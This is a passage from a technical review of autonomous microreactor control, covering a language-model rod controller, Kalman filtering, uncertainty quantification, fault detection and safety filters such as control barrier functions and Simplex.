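In late 2025, a group led from the University of Illinois described a different kind of learned controller in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to write control commands as text. The model takes a desired change in power and outputs a string of numbers specifying how far to move each bank of control rods. These rods do the same job in a large water-cooled reactor as drums do in a microreactor. The model first learned what valid commands look like, and then which commands go with which power changes.

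Lee and colleagues justify this design by noting that many commands have the same effect. Moving one bank a long way or two banks a short way can bring the reactor to the same power. A conventional network trained to imitate examples tends towards the average of the valid answers, which may itself be wrong, whereas a language model can output one of them. They therefore ran each command in a reactor simulator and counted it as a success if the final power was close enough to the request, regardless of how closely the command resembled the examples.

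With 1,000 training examples, 6% of the model's commands brought power to within 1% of the target. Training on 100,000 examples raised this to 92%. About 95% of the model's commands moved a single bank, although the training examples covered four types of manoeuvre evenly. After some adaptation, the model succeeded more than 94% of the time on a second, simpler simulator.

An 8% failure rate is high for a controller, even if most of the failures are near misses. At the largest training size, no command in 2,000 trials left power more than 10% from the target. By the usual rule of thumb, this means with 95% confidence that the true rate of such misses is at most about 1 in 670. A controller that acted once a minute would make 670 decisions in about 11 hours. Repeated commands might correct earlier misses or compound them, and the trials could not establish which, because each was a single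 command from a healthy starting point. Lee and colleagues say they did not cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or uncertainty, and they describe the model as a candidate component inside a system of checks.

The text output makes the controller look easier to understand than it is. Like a PID log, the output shows which bank moves and how far. It doesn't show why the model prefers that bank, which depends on 360 million parameters. If the same model explained its choice in a sentence, that explanation would also need to be verified.

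### How the methods compare

| Method | Tracking in the studies above | Guarantees | Computing per decision | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Average error 0.37% on steep ramps, 0.006% over hours | Standard stability analysis near the tuned condition; no built-in limits on temperature | A few multiplications | Anyone can recompute it by hand |
| Model predictive control | Largest error 0.234% at 20% per minute | Keeps within limits if the model is right and a solution exists | A small optimisation; heavy with a detailed nonlinear model | Forecast and active limits are visible |
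| Reinforcement learning | Average error 0.15% on steep ramps, 0.26% over hours | None without added checks | A few thousand multiplications, after long training | Repeatable, but the reasons are hidden |
| Language model | 92% of single commands within 1% | None without added checks | Hundreds of millions of operations for each piece of text | Clear command, hidden reasons |
| Finite state machine | Sets modes and targets only | A program can check every listed path | A table lookup | A written rule for each change |

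The tracking figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tests and neither study compared predictive control with reinforcement learning directly. In Tunkle and colleagues' practice run, demand changes by 70 percentage points in 200 seconds. That averages more than 20% per minute, even counting the stretches where demand was level, and their test run was harsher. Kochunas used gentler ramps and a more realistic simulated core.

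The ranking probably would not matter much. The difference between an average error of 0.37% and one of 0.15% is about 50 kilowatts of heat in a 22-megawatt reactor, and the heat stored in the core and coolant would absorb most of it before a customer noticed. For an unattended reactor, it should matter more how the controller responds when a drum sticks, when xenon drifts for hours or when demand would take the fuel past its temperature limit. On present evidence, that favours predictive control for the drums where several limits interact, PID where one loop is enough, and a finite state machine above them. The case for learned policies is strongest where a full model is too slow to optimise in real time, such as when shaping power across the core with many drums. Tunkle and colleagues see this use as the real potential of their method, but their point model of the core could not test it.

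## Estimating the reactor's condition and the error in the estimate

A predictive controller can keep fuel below a temperature limit only if it has a good estimate of the fuel temperature. Instruments measure some of the quantities a controller needs, with some error, and software has to infer the rest. Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019), in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, call full information about a reactor's state "virtually impossible" to obtain. Most microreactor cores are small and run hotter than 500 °C, so they have little room for sensors, and the sensors that fit have to last for years in harsh conditions.

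An estimate of 700 °C is incomplete without an error range. If the limit is 750 °C, there is plenty of room to raise power when the likely error is 5 degrees, but almost none when it is 40.

### Where the error comes from

Engineers often divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatory uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness, which better data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so data can help. For a reactor with nobody on site, it helps to separate the sources of error further, because different sources call for different data.

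| Source of error | Example | Does more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | A thermocouple's readings scatter by a few degrees from second to second | Averaging helps, though the next single reading is as noisy as ever |
| Sensor drift | After a year, the same thermocouple reads 10 degrees high | More readings from that sensor don't help; an independent sensor does |
| Unmeasured quantities | Xenon in the core, or the temperature at the hottest point of the fuel | Only if something measurable responds to them |
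| Changing parameters | The effect of turning a drum changes as fuel burns | Yes, if the data are recent and the reactor has moved enough to show the effect |
| Errors in the model | A model treats a lopsided core as a single point | Data can expose the error, but only a better model removes it |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A heat pipe fails, and no training run included that | Yes, but the data must come from those conditions |

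Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 10 °C to 1 °C, but if the sensor has drifted and reads 10 °C high, the average will also be 10 °C high. Ramuhalli and Cetiner rank gaps in sensor coverage as a more important source of uncertainty than drift or failed sensors, which is plausible for a core with only a few thermocouples.

The controller's forecasts depend on parameters that change over time. In Kochunas's tests, the two that mattered most were the delayed neutron fraction and the effect of each degree of drum rotation, both of which change as fuel burns.

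Errors in the plant model can do harm even when every sensor works. In one simulation by Lim and colleagues, the reference governor predicted that a power target would push the secondary coolant past its limit of 617 °C, so it lowered the target. But the governor's learned model forecast the temperature slightly too low during the power change, and the coolant still exceeded the limit.

### Combining a forecast with a reading

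The standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy readings is the Kalman filter. It repeats two steps. A model first predicts the present state from the last estimate, and the filter then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The size of the move depends on how uncertain each one is:

$$K=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_m^2},\qquad \hat T=T_p+K\,(T_m-T_p),\qquad \hat\sigma^2=(1-K)\,\sigma_p^2$$

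T_p is the predicted temperature and T_m is the measured temperature, with standard deviations σ_p and σ_m. The gain K is the fraction of the difference T_m − T_p that the filter adds to T_p.

Suppose the model predicts 700 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the thermocouple reads 712 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The gain is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the estimate moves up by a fifth of the 12-degree gap, to 702.4 °C. The new variance is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 °C, so the combined estimate is more precise than either source alone.

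Before the next reading, the model carries the estimate forward, and its own imperfections add some uncertainty. If they add a variance of 5 each second, the prediction is back to 25 and the cycle repeats with the same gain. If the readings stop, the filter has only its predictions. After a minute the variance is 20 + 60 × 5 = 320, and the standard deviation has grown from 4.5 to about 18 °C. (In a real core, temperature feedback would slow this growth.)

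These error figures are correct only if the filter's assumptions hold. Suppose the true temperature stays at 700 °C and the model predicts no change, but the thermocouple drifts to read 12 degrees high. Every second, the filter closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its estimate and the reading, so after ten seconds the estimate is almost 11 degrees too high. The stated standard deviation is still 4.5 degrees, because the filter calculates it from the assumed noise, not from the readings. Comparing three thermocouples at the same spot would usually reveal one that has drifted, unless all three age in the same way.

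A Kalman filter can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures, using correlations from the model. Suppose the thermocouple sits on the wall of the core, and the model predicts that the fuel's hottest point is at 900 °C, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees and a correlation of 0.8 with the wall temperature. The same reading of 712 °C then raises the fuel estimate by 5.8 degrees but lowers its standard deviation only from 15 to 14.0 degrees. Because the correlation comes from the model, nobody can check it without a sensor in the fuel.

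The basic Kalman filter assumes linear relationships, but reactors behave nonlinearly. An unscented Kalman filter runs a few chosen states through the nonlinear model and computes the new mean and spread from the results. An ensemble Kalman filter does the same with a random sample of states. Lim and colleagues use an ensemble filter to correct the estimated state of the plant and the coefficients of their learned plant model, so the model can change as the plant wears.

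Li, Huang and Deng (2026), in *An Adjoint-Based Differentiable Physics Framework for Online Parameter Inversion*, tested how well such filters recover a changing parameter. The parameter was how much reactivity changes for each degree that the reflector around the core warms. They built a digital twin of a 400-kilowatt gas-cooled space reactor, which is a computer model that takes in measurements from the particular reactor it represents. A more detailed simulation stood in for the real plant. They also developed an estimator that searches for the parameter value that makes the simulation best fit a whole window of readings.

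| Average error in the parameter | All states measured, steady | All states measured, after a sudden change | Four sensors, steady | Four sensors, after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 0.32% | 5.11% | 2.02% | 3.75% |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 5.14% | 0.83% | 4.26% | 2.69% |
| Window-fitting estimator | 0.45% | 0.43% | 0.43% | 2.23% |

With all states measured, the unscented filter was the best of the three in steady conditions, but its error was 16 times larger after the parameter jumped by about 20%. The new estimator's lead in the last column could be due to chance. The ensemble filter's first three figures leave out runs that exceeded a time limit. In the first case, half of its runs had not finished after 75 minutes, so it is too slow for a controller that acts every second. In the sudden-change test with all sensors, every method started from the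 reactor's true state, an advantage it would not have in a real plant.

Most of the error came from simplifications in the twin rather than from the sensors. Li and colleagues calculated that 0.5% noise in the readings would, by itself, limit the accuracy of any unbiased method to about 0.023%. Even the smallest error in the table, 0.32%, is about 14 times larger. The simplifications shift the estimate by on the order of 0.5%, however many readings arrive. That offset is known only because the "plant" was another simulation.

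The study also simulated fouling by changing a heat exchanger's performance by about 20%. Readings from four sensors (for power, turbine inlet temperature, compressor inlet pressure and flow) were not enough to determine this change, because quite different amounts of fouling produce almost the same readings. The software holds such a parameter at its assumed value, so an operator looking at the twin would see a steady, plausible number for the heat exchanger that is not based on any measurement.

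### How learned models report uncertainty

A neural network normally outputs a single number, such as the predicted temperature a minute from now. Several methods add an error range, and they differ in what they treat as uncertain.

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new situation with earlier ones. The designer chooses a function that sets how strongly the outputs for two situations correlate, depending on how similar the inputs are. If temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 20 °C overall, and a new situation has a correlation c with a single exact earlier measurement, the standard deviation of the prediction is

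$$20\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The estimated error is 8.7 °C at a correlation of 0.9 and 17.3 °C at 0.5. Far from all earlier data it returns to the full 20 °C, as it should in unfamiliar conditions. The method's weakness is its dependence on the correlation function. If the designer assumes that temperature varies smoothly and a valve sticks, the estimated error will be too small.

In a Bayesian neural network, each connection's weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The software draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each and reports the spread of the answers. Calculating the distributions exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate them. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs less computation, switches off a random selection of neurons on each run.

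A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same structure, trained from different random starting points so that they end up different. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose each gives a standard deviation of 4 °C for the scatter in the data, and the means differ with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The variances add, 16 + 9 = 25, so the total standard deviation is 5 °C. More training data can reduce the disagreement between the networks but not the scatter in the data. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all learned from the same data. If none of that data included a failed pump, they can all be wrong in the same way when a pump fails.

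Wu and colleagues compared these methods on measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Technicians irradiate copper wires along the fuel assemblies and count the resulting radioactivity to find the neutron flux at each height. The counts have a statistical error of about 7%. The models predicted the flux from the height along the assembly and the position of the control rods.

Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles all followed the measured profiles closely, but the ensemble gave the narrowest 95% ranges and dropout the widest. Wu and colleagues suspect that the ensemble may understate its error where the data vary most. On an artificial problem with a known answer, however, the ensemble's ranges were among the two closest to the truth, while dropout's barely changed when the scatter in the data changed. Because the choice of method can change the error range on the same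 data, an engineer has to test the range on the plant in question.

Past operating cycles at SAFARI-1 cover only about 100 of the 600 millimetres the control rods can travel. Wu and colleagues judged that extrapolation added little to the error for the control assemblies they examined. The comparison therefore does not show which method would give a range that reflects the actual error when the rods are outside those 100 millimetres.

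### Error ranges from past mistakes

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It treats the model as a sealed box and measures how wrong it has been. The engineer sets aside data that the model never saw in training, records the size of each error and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the half-width is the error at rank

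$$u=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where n is the number of past errors and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 199 past errors and a target of 95%, u = 0.95 × 200 = 190. Suppose the 190th smallest error is 8 °C. The range for a forecast of 700 °C is then 692 to 708 °C. The 199 errors divide the number line into 200 gaps, and if the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of them. It therefore lands in one of the first 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. The 95% is an average over possible sets of past errors. For any one set of 199, the true coverage will typically be between 92% and 98%.

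The range is reliable only if the new error comes from the same source as the past errors. This condition is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new errors would not change their joint distribution. It fails as a reactor ages. Suppose the past errors were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 °C, which gives the 8-degree half-width above. If drift then adds 6 degrees to every error, the same range contains the truth only 69% of the time. A change of operating regime has a similar effect, because errors collected during months of steady running are a poor guide to the errors during a fast ramp. Errors collected close together are also a problem, since 199 errors taken one second apart on one afternoon are closer to a single piece of evidence than to 199.

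Continually replacing old errors with recent ones works as a remedy only for measured quantities. For the temperature at an unmeasured point, recent errors can come only from a simulation, and those errors do not include the difference between the simulation and the plant.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds on average, not in each case. In the artificial problem that Wu and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the scatter rises from 0.1 at the edges of the range to 1.0 in the middle. A band of constant width needs a half-width of about 1.3 to cover 95% of such data. It then covers practically every point at the edges but only 81% in the middle, where a warning would be most useful. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) reports the same pattern in software that infers unmeasured quantities, tested on fluid flow,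 metal deformation and cosmic radiation. Coverage was near 95% overall, and the shortfalls tended to occur where sensors were sparse or conditions changed sharply from place to place.

The engineer can partly remedy this in two ways. The first is to sort past errors into bins, for instance by power level, and compute a separate range for each bin. The guarantee then holds within each bin, but each bin contains fewer errors, and a 95% range needs at least 19 errors in its bin. The second is to divide each past error by the predicted difficulty of its case, compute a range from the results, and multiply that range by the predicted difficulty of the new case, so that harder cases get wider ranges.

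In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026) applied the second remedy to a network that supplies data for reactor physics calculations. For a given fuel composition, the network outputs 2,880 correction factors for the chance that a neutron reacts with each of 90 kinds of nucleus. They left this network unchanged and trained two more, one to predict its error and one to predict the statistical noise in its training simulations. Combining the two predictions gave much narrower ranges at the same coverage, and true values that fell outside a range missed it by much less. The data came from 10,000 simulations of one fuel pin, with all compositions drawn using the same sampling scheme, so exchangeability held by design.

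Nuclear engineers took up conformal prediction only recently. In March 2025 Wu and colleagues knew of no application in the field. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction*, Kim and Yang (2026) used the method to predict how much metals swell under irradiation, and found coverage close to the target on unseen experimental data. Swelling and neutron data are both inputs to a reactor's design. A live estimate of an ageing plant's condition is harder because the calibration data go out of date during operation.

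### Checking the stated error

A model's uncertainty is calibrated when its ranges contain the true value as often as stated. The basic test is to count how often they do. If a calibrated model gives 95% ranges for 200 independent cases, about 190 of the true values should fall inside, and random variation will usually leave the count between 184 and 196. A count of 170 means the ranges are too narrow. The engineer can repeat the count for 50% and 80% ranges, since a model may estimate the frequency of ordinary errors correctly but not that of large ones.

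Counting is not enough, because a range from 0 to 2,000 °C always contains the fuel temperature. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for the narrowest ranges that still achieve the coverage, and for ranges that widen outside the training data. A score can combine coverage and width in one number. A common choice, the negative log-likelihood, is (apart from a constant)

$$\ln\sigma+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

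where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and σ the stated standard deviation. Lower is better. For an error of 10 °C, a stated σ of 5 scores 3.6, a σ of 10 scores 2.8 and a σ of 50 scores 3.9, so the score penalises overconfidence and vagueness alike.

An overall coverage figure can still hide poor coverage in the hours that matter. Suppose a system's 95% ranges contain the true value in 98% of 1,000 hours of steady running, but in only 40% of 50 hours of start-ups and faults. Overall, they contain it in 1,000 of 1,050 hours, or about 95%, so the system looks perfectly calibrated. For an unattended reactor, coverage has to be reported separately for each kind of operation, and the rare kinds have the least data.

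### A test rig with five hidden temperatures

In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast temperatures throughout a plant, including places with no sensor. The plant is an electrically heated rig that runs at modest temperatures, with three coolant loops and no nuclear fuel. Their digital twin divides the rig into 17 parts. Twelve have temperature sensors, and the other five (a mixing chamber and both sides of two heat exchangers) have none.

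The model is a graph in which each part of the rig is a node and each pipe or heat-exchanger wall is a link. A neural network passes information along the links and outputs how fast each temperature is changing. A numerical integrator then uses these rates to step the temperatures forward in time, which is why the method is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

To start a forecast, the twin needs values for the five hidden temperatures. A simple linear formula estimates them from neighbouring sensors, heater power and flow rates. For the heat exchangers, adding power and flow to the formula cut the average error from about 2.2 to 0.6 °C. Once the forecast starts, it uses each prediction to make the next and is not corrected with new readings.

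On simulated runs kept out of training, the forecast's average error at points without sensors was 0.54 °C after 10 seconds, 0.91 °C after one minute and 2.18 °C after five minutes. At points with sensors, it was 0.17 °C, 1.20 °C and 3.66 °C. The forecast was more accurate at the points without sensors at one and five minutes because errors built up along the pipes, and the heat exchangers partly corrected them. Training had covered only about a minute at a time.

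The twin estimates an error range by running 64 forecasts in parallel on one graphics card. A one-minute forecast takes under two seconds, which is fast enough for control. All 64 runs use the same trained network and differ only in their inputs, which the software varies within the accuracy of the instruments (1 °C for the loop thermocouples and 5% for flow and heater power). The resulting range shows how instrument errors affect the forecast, and most of its width comes from errors in power and flow. It leaves out the network's own error, which a deep ensemble would at least partly include, so it should be too narrow wherever the network is wrong.

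The researchers then adapted the network to the real rig with 30 recorded sequences of five minutes each, used nine more for validation and kept one for the final test. In that test, heater power rose from 0 to 10 kilowatts, fell to 5 and rose to 7. The measured temperatures followed the forecast band closely. This is good evidence that a model trained mostly on simulation can transfer to hardware with little data, but weak evidence about calibration, because errors within a run are correlated and one run cannot establish a 95% coverage rate. The estimates of the five hidden temperatures looked smooth and physically reasonable, but their accuracy is unknown because there were no thermometers at those points.

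### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

When conditions fall outside the range of the training data, both the estimate and its stated error range may be wrong. A separate detector can check for signs of such conditions.

The Kalman filter already calculates what is needed to check for faults. The difference between a reading and its prediction, called the residual, should have a known spread. In the earlier example its standard deviation is √(25 + 100), or 11.2 °C, so the 12-degree gap was ordinary. If a faulty thermocouple suddenly reads 45 degrees too high, the expected residual is about four standard deviations. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. The table assumes one reading per second and normally distributed noise.

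| Alarm threshold | False alarms per sensor | Chance of missing the 45-degree jump on the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 233 a day | 15% |
| 4 standard deviations | 5 a day | 49% |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 every 20 days | 84% |

Waiting for more readings improves the trade-off between false alarms and misses. If the detector averages five readings and keeps the threshold at 5 standard deviations of that average, the chance of a miss falls back to about 15%, even though the filter has absorbed part of the jump by then. This delays detection by a few seconds, which is usually acceptable because power changes slowly in normal operation. Slow drift is harder to catch, since the filter follows it and the residuals stay small. Readings deliberately falsified to agree with the model can go undetected in the same way.

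A residual test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify it. To do that, a program can sort the plant's condition into classes such as "normal" or "valve left closed" and give each a probability. If an ensemble of models does this, two measures describe the uncertainty in their averaged probabilities. Entropy measures the total uncertainty and is highest when the classes are equally likely. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the separate models, and it measures how much the models disagree. If every model gives two classes 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The readings fit both classes, and another sensor might distinguish them. If half the models give one class 100% and the other half give the other class 100%, the entropy and the mutual information are both 1 bit. The models disagree, probably because the training data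 contained little like this situation.

Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024) used these two measures to study how to identify incidents such as human errors in plant operation, using data from a physical test bed. They looked for models that were both accurate and certain, and combined the measures with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. This could show an operator which sensor readings led to the diagnosis and which made it doubtful. They conclude that the combination could explain errors better to operators. A confident mistake is worse than a correct diagnosis with low stated certainty, because it leads to the wrong remedy, while the uncertain diagnosis can prompt a second look.

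Another kind of detector learns only what normal operation looks like, so nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. The prototype in *GURU* used the power, average fuel temperature and average moderator temperature from reference operating records of heat-pipe microreactors. A neural network converts each short stretch of data into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance from that list to the nearest ones from normal operation. When the developers added artificial disturbances to the temperature sensors, the heat removal and the power, the score rose during each disturbance and fell back between them.

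The developers reasonably call this a "sanity check". Older statistical detectors also caught many of the disturbances, especially those that directly shifted a measured quantity. Four ways of computing the score from the same network gave markedly different results, and performance also depended on the threshold and the choice of normal data. Picking the best of the four after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it performs.

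The comparison uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faults caught and the share of normal data correctly passed. The discussion does not give separate miss and false-alarm rates, and an unattended site needs both. A detector that catches 95% of faults, correctly passes 95% of normal data and checks once a minute would raise 72 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a month, fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would be genuine.

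GURU's design gives every learned component a gate that diverts unfamiliar inputs to a validated fallback, but its developers have not yet built the gate into all the components. Their work on aircraft simulations shows why they want the gate. A learned component proposed settings for an airflow calculation with a stated confidence of 90%, but the calculation failed to converge. That failure exposed the mistake before anyone relied on the result. Without such a check, a reactor controller may discover an error in its estimate only from readings that arrive after the drums have moved.

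## Acting safely when the estimate may be wrong

The less certain a controller is of the fuel temperature, the less power it should allow, even when the estimate itself is the same. Suppose a reactor is running at 80% power and its hottest fuel is at an estimated 715 °C, with a limit of 750 °C. The customer asks for full power. If each extra percent of power warms the fuel by 2 °C, the controller could go to 97.5% if the estimate were exact. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 4 °C and the owner accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk of crossing the limit, the controller should stop at 91%. With a standard deviation of 8 °C it should stop at 85%, and with 15 °C it should cut power to 74%.

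### Turning an error range into a margin

These figures come from a chance constraint, a rule that caps the probability of crossing a limit. If the temperature T has a predicted mean μ and normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, then

$$\Pr(T>T_{\max})\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mu\le T_{\max}-z\,\sigma$$

where z is the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with probability ε. For a 5% risk z is 1.645, so with σ = 8 °C the predicted mean must stay below 750 − 13.2, or about 737 °C. For a 0.1% risk z is 3.09 and the mean must stay below about 725 °C. Cutting the risk by a factor of 50 therefore costs less than 12 degrees, or about 6% of full power in this example.

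The margin is too small if σ is underestimated or the thermocouple reads low. If the true σ is 12 °C, a controller that keeps to 725 °C runs a 2% risk, 20 times what its designer intended. If σ is right but the thermocouple has drifted and reads 10 °C low, the risk is 3.3%.

Errors that don't follow a bell curve matter most when the accepted risk is small. The table gives the highest permitted mean for the same 8-degree standard deviation under three assumptions.

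| Assumption about the errors | 5% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 737 °C | 725 °C |
| Heavy tails (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 739 °C | 703 °C |
| Any shape at all | 715 °C | 497 °C |

A heavy-tailed distribution has more very large errors than a bell curve, and more small ones to balance them. The bell curve therefore gives a margin that is slightly too large at 5% but too small at 0.1%, where a controller that relied on it would cross the limit about six times as often as planned. The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution and caps the probability that an error exceeds k standard deviations on one side at 1/(1 + k²). The resulting margin is safe but too large to be useful for a reactor that has to run at 700 °C. Conformal prediction avoids assuming a shape by taking the margin from recorded errors, but a 0.1% margin then needs at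 least 999 past errors from the same kind of operation.

A small risk each second can also add up over a minute. If each of 60 one-second steps carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of crossing the limit at some point in the minute could be as high as 6%. Limiting the risk for the whole minute to 0.1%, divided equally among the steps, lowers the permitted mean to about 717 °C. This is cautious, since errors a second apart tend to rise and fall together. The margin should also grow with the length of the forecast. In the digital twin that Almukhametov and colleagues built, the average error at points without sensors was more than twice as large five minutes ahead as one minute ahead. If those errors were normal and centred on zero, a 0.1% risk would need a margin of about 3.5 °C at one minute and 8.4 °C at five.

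### Planning for the worst case

Robust model predictive control replaces probabilities with a bound. Its model contains an unknown disturbance w, and the plan must respect every limit for every disturbance in a chosen set W:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+w_k,\qquad w_k\in W$$

If the model can be wrong by up to 1 °C each second, the errors could add up to 30 °C over a 30-second forecast, and the plan would have to stay under 720 °C. Designers avoid most of this margin by adding a simple feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. If the rule removes a fifth of any deviation every second, the actual temperature stays within 1/0.2 = 5 °C of the plan, and the plan can go up to 745 °C. This band around the plan is called a tube. The planner has to leave some drum speed unused for the feedback rule's corrections. The 5 °C margin covers only forecasting errors. Error in the present estimate needs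 its own margin, because feedback cannot correct a deviation that the sensors do not detect.

A careful design also requires every plan to end in a state from which a simple control law can keep the reactor within its limits indefinitely. If the optimiser later fails to find a new plan, the controller can finish the old one and then switch to the simple law, which largely solves the problem as long as the disturbances stay inside W. Choosing W is the hard part because a bell curve has no largest error. The engineer has to pick a cut-off, and the guarantee does not cover anything beyond it.

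### Trimming the request

A reference governor leaves the existing control loops alone and adjusts the setpoint they receive. If the last permitted setpoint was v and the request is r, the simplest version computes

$$v_k=v_{k-1}+\kappa\,(r_k-v_{k-1}),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

It uses the largest κ for which its model predicts that all limits would hold if the setpoint then stayed constant. In the opening example, with an 8-degree standard deviation, κ is about 0.26, so the request is reduced from 100% to 85%.

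The version in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* is an add-on that operators can bypass to reach the underlying control loops directly. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) applies a variant called a command governor to a simulated molten salt loop. The governor adjusts several setpoints together by solving a small optimisation problem. Its limits can change at every time step, so a designer could tighten them whenever the error range widens.

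Both need an accurate model of the plant with its control loops running. In the digital twin that Lim and colleagues designed, a faster approximate model replaces the detailed simulation, which is too slow to run alongside the plant. If such a model forecasts a temperature slightly too low, a governor can let the plant cross a limit, so the margin has to cover the forecasting error. The simple governor also works only if the present setpoint is safe to keep. If the standard deviation jumps from 8 to 15 °C, even 80% power carries too much risk, and no κ between 0 and 1 lowers the power, so something else has to.

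### Correcting each command

A safety filter checks every command just before it reaches the equipment and changes it as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, a number computed from the reactor's state that is negative whenever the state is unsafe. As *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) sets it out, the filter solves

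$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{req}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where u_req is the requested command and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The safety margin h may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains.

Let h = 725 − T, where T is the fuel temperature in °C and 725 °C is the limit after subtracting the uncertainty margin, and let α(h) = 0.05h per second. The filter lets the fuel warm by at most 1 °C per second at 705 °C, 0.25 °C per second at 720 °C, and not at all at 725 °C. Suppose that at 720 °C the coolant is removing heat equal to 80% of full power, and each percent of power above that warms the fuel by 0.05 °C per second. The filter passes any power request up to 85% unchanged and cuts anything higher to 85%, whether the request came from a PID loop or a neural network.

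*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter for controllers that act at fixed intervals. One setting, between 0 and 1, determines how early the filter intervenes. With 20 degrees of margin left, a setting of 1 would let a single step use all of it, while 0.1 would allow only 2 degrees. If the state is already outside the safe region, the filter requires steady progress back rather than an immediate jump, which would probably be more than the drums could deliver.

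Drum commands are harder to filter than power requests. Drum speed changes the drum angle, which changes reactivity, then power, then temperature, so a command has no immediate effect on how fast the fuel is warming. The filter therefore has to include the rates of change along this chain as well as the temperature. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes a condition that does this and notes that higher settings make it less restrictive but more short-sighted.

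The guarantee holds only if there is always a permitted command that satisfies the condition. A function that ignores the drums' top speed may require a correction they can't make. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls finding a suitable function "generally challenging" and constructs one from a backup policy. This function measures how much margin would remain if the backup policy took over now.

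A filter can also keep a reactor within its limits but make it operate poorly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines filtered systems that settle at an unwanted operating point, cycle endlessly or drift without bound. In a reactor, if a learned controller kept commanding 100% power and the filter kept cutting it to 85%, the plant could stay at 85% for weeks. Such interference can be limited by defining a region where the filter never acts on the existing controller's commands. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) does this for systems with polynomial equations, so a plant could add the filter without disturbing its normal control.

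### Switching to a simpler controller

Sometimes the main controller itself is the problem, and correcting its commands one at a time is not enough. In an arrangement called Simplex, the complex main controller runs the plant while a monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still recover from the present state. The monitor switches to the simple controller just before recovery would become impossible. For a microreactor, the simple controller could be a PID loop with a fixed, low power setpoint.

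The monitor must switch to the backup early, because the fuel keeps warming until the backup takes effect. Suppose the complex controller could make the fuel warm by at most 0.5 °C per second, the monitor checks once a second, and the drums take another two seconds to respond. If the temperature then rises 4 degrees further before the backup reverses it, the monitor must switch at 725 − 1.5 − 4 = 719.5 °C. This calculation requires a model of the plant under the simple backup controller and a worst-case heating rate for the complex one, but no knowledge of how the complex controller makes decisions. Its developers can therefore retrain it without proving it safe again, provided the worst-case rate still holds.

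Unlike the protection system, the backup keeps the reactor producing power. The monitor and the backup both need good measurements. If all three programs read the same drifting thermocouple, switching between them does not correct the error.

### Training a controller to respect limits

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) at Argonne National Laboratory tried to build the limits into the training of a learned controller. They simulated a 320-megawatt salt-cooled reactor in which the agent sets the power target and three PID loops carry it out by adjusting reactivity and two pumps. The agent must follow demand while keeping two temperatures in the secondary circuit within limits that change over time. These limits protect components from wear and are much stricter than those needed to protect the core.

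The researchers began with a chance constraint on the whole run: the probability of staying within every limit throughout must be high. A learning algorithm can't optimise this directly, so they replaced it with a stricter condition on the expected number of violations. At each time step the agent then receives

$$-(p_t-a_t)^2-\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k$$

where p is the demand, a is the agent's power target, and C_k is 1 if limit k is broken and 0 otherwise. The weights λ_k start at zero. Training raises them slowly as long as the agent breaks the limits too often and never lowers them, so the agent first learns to follow demand and then to give some of it up.

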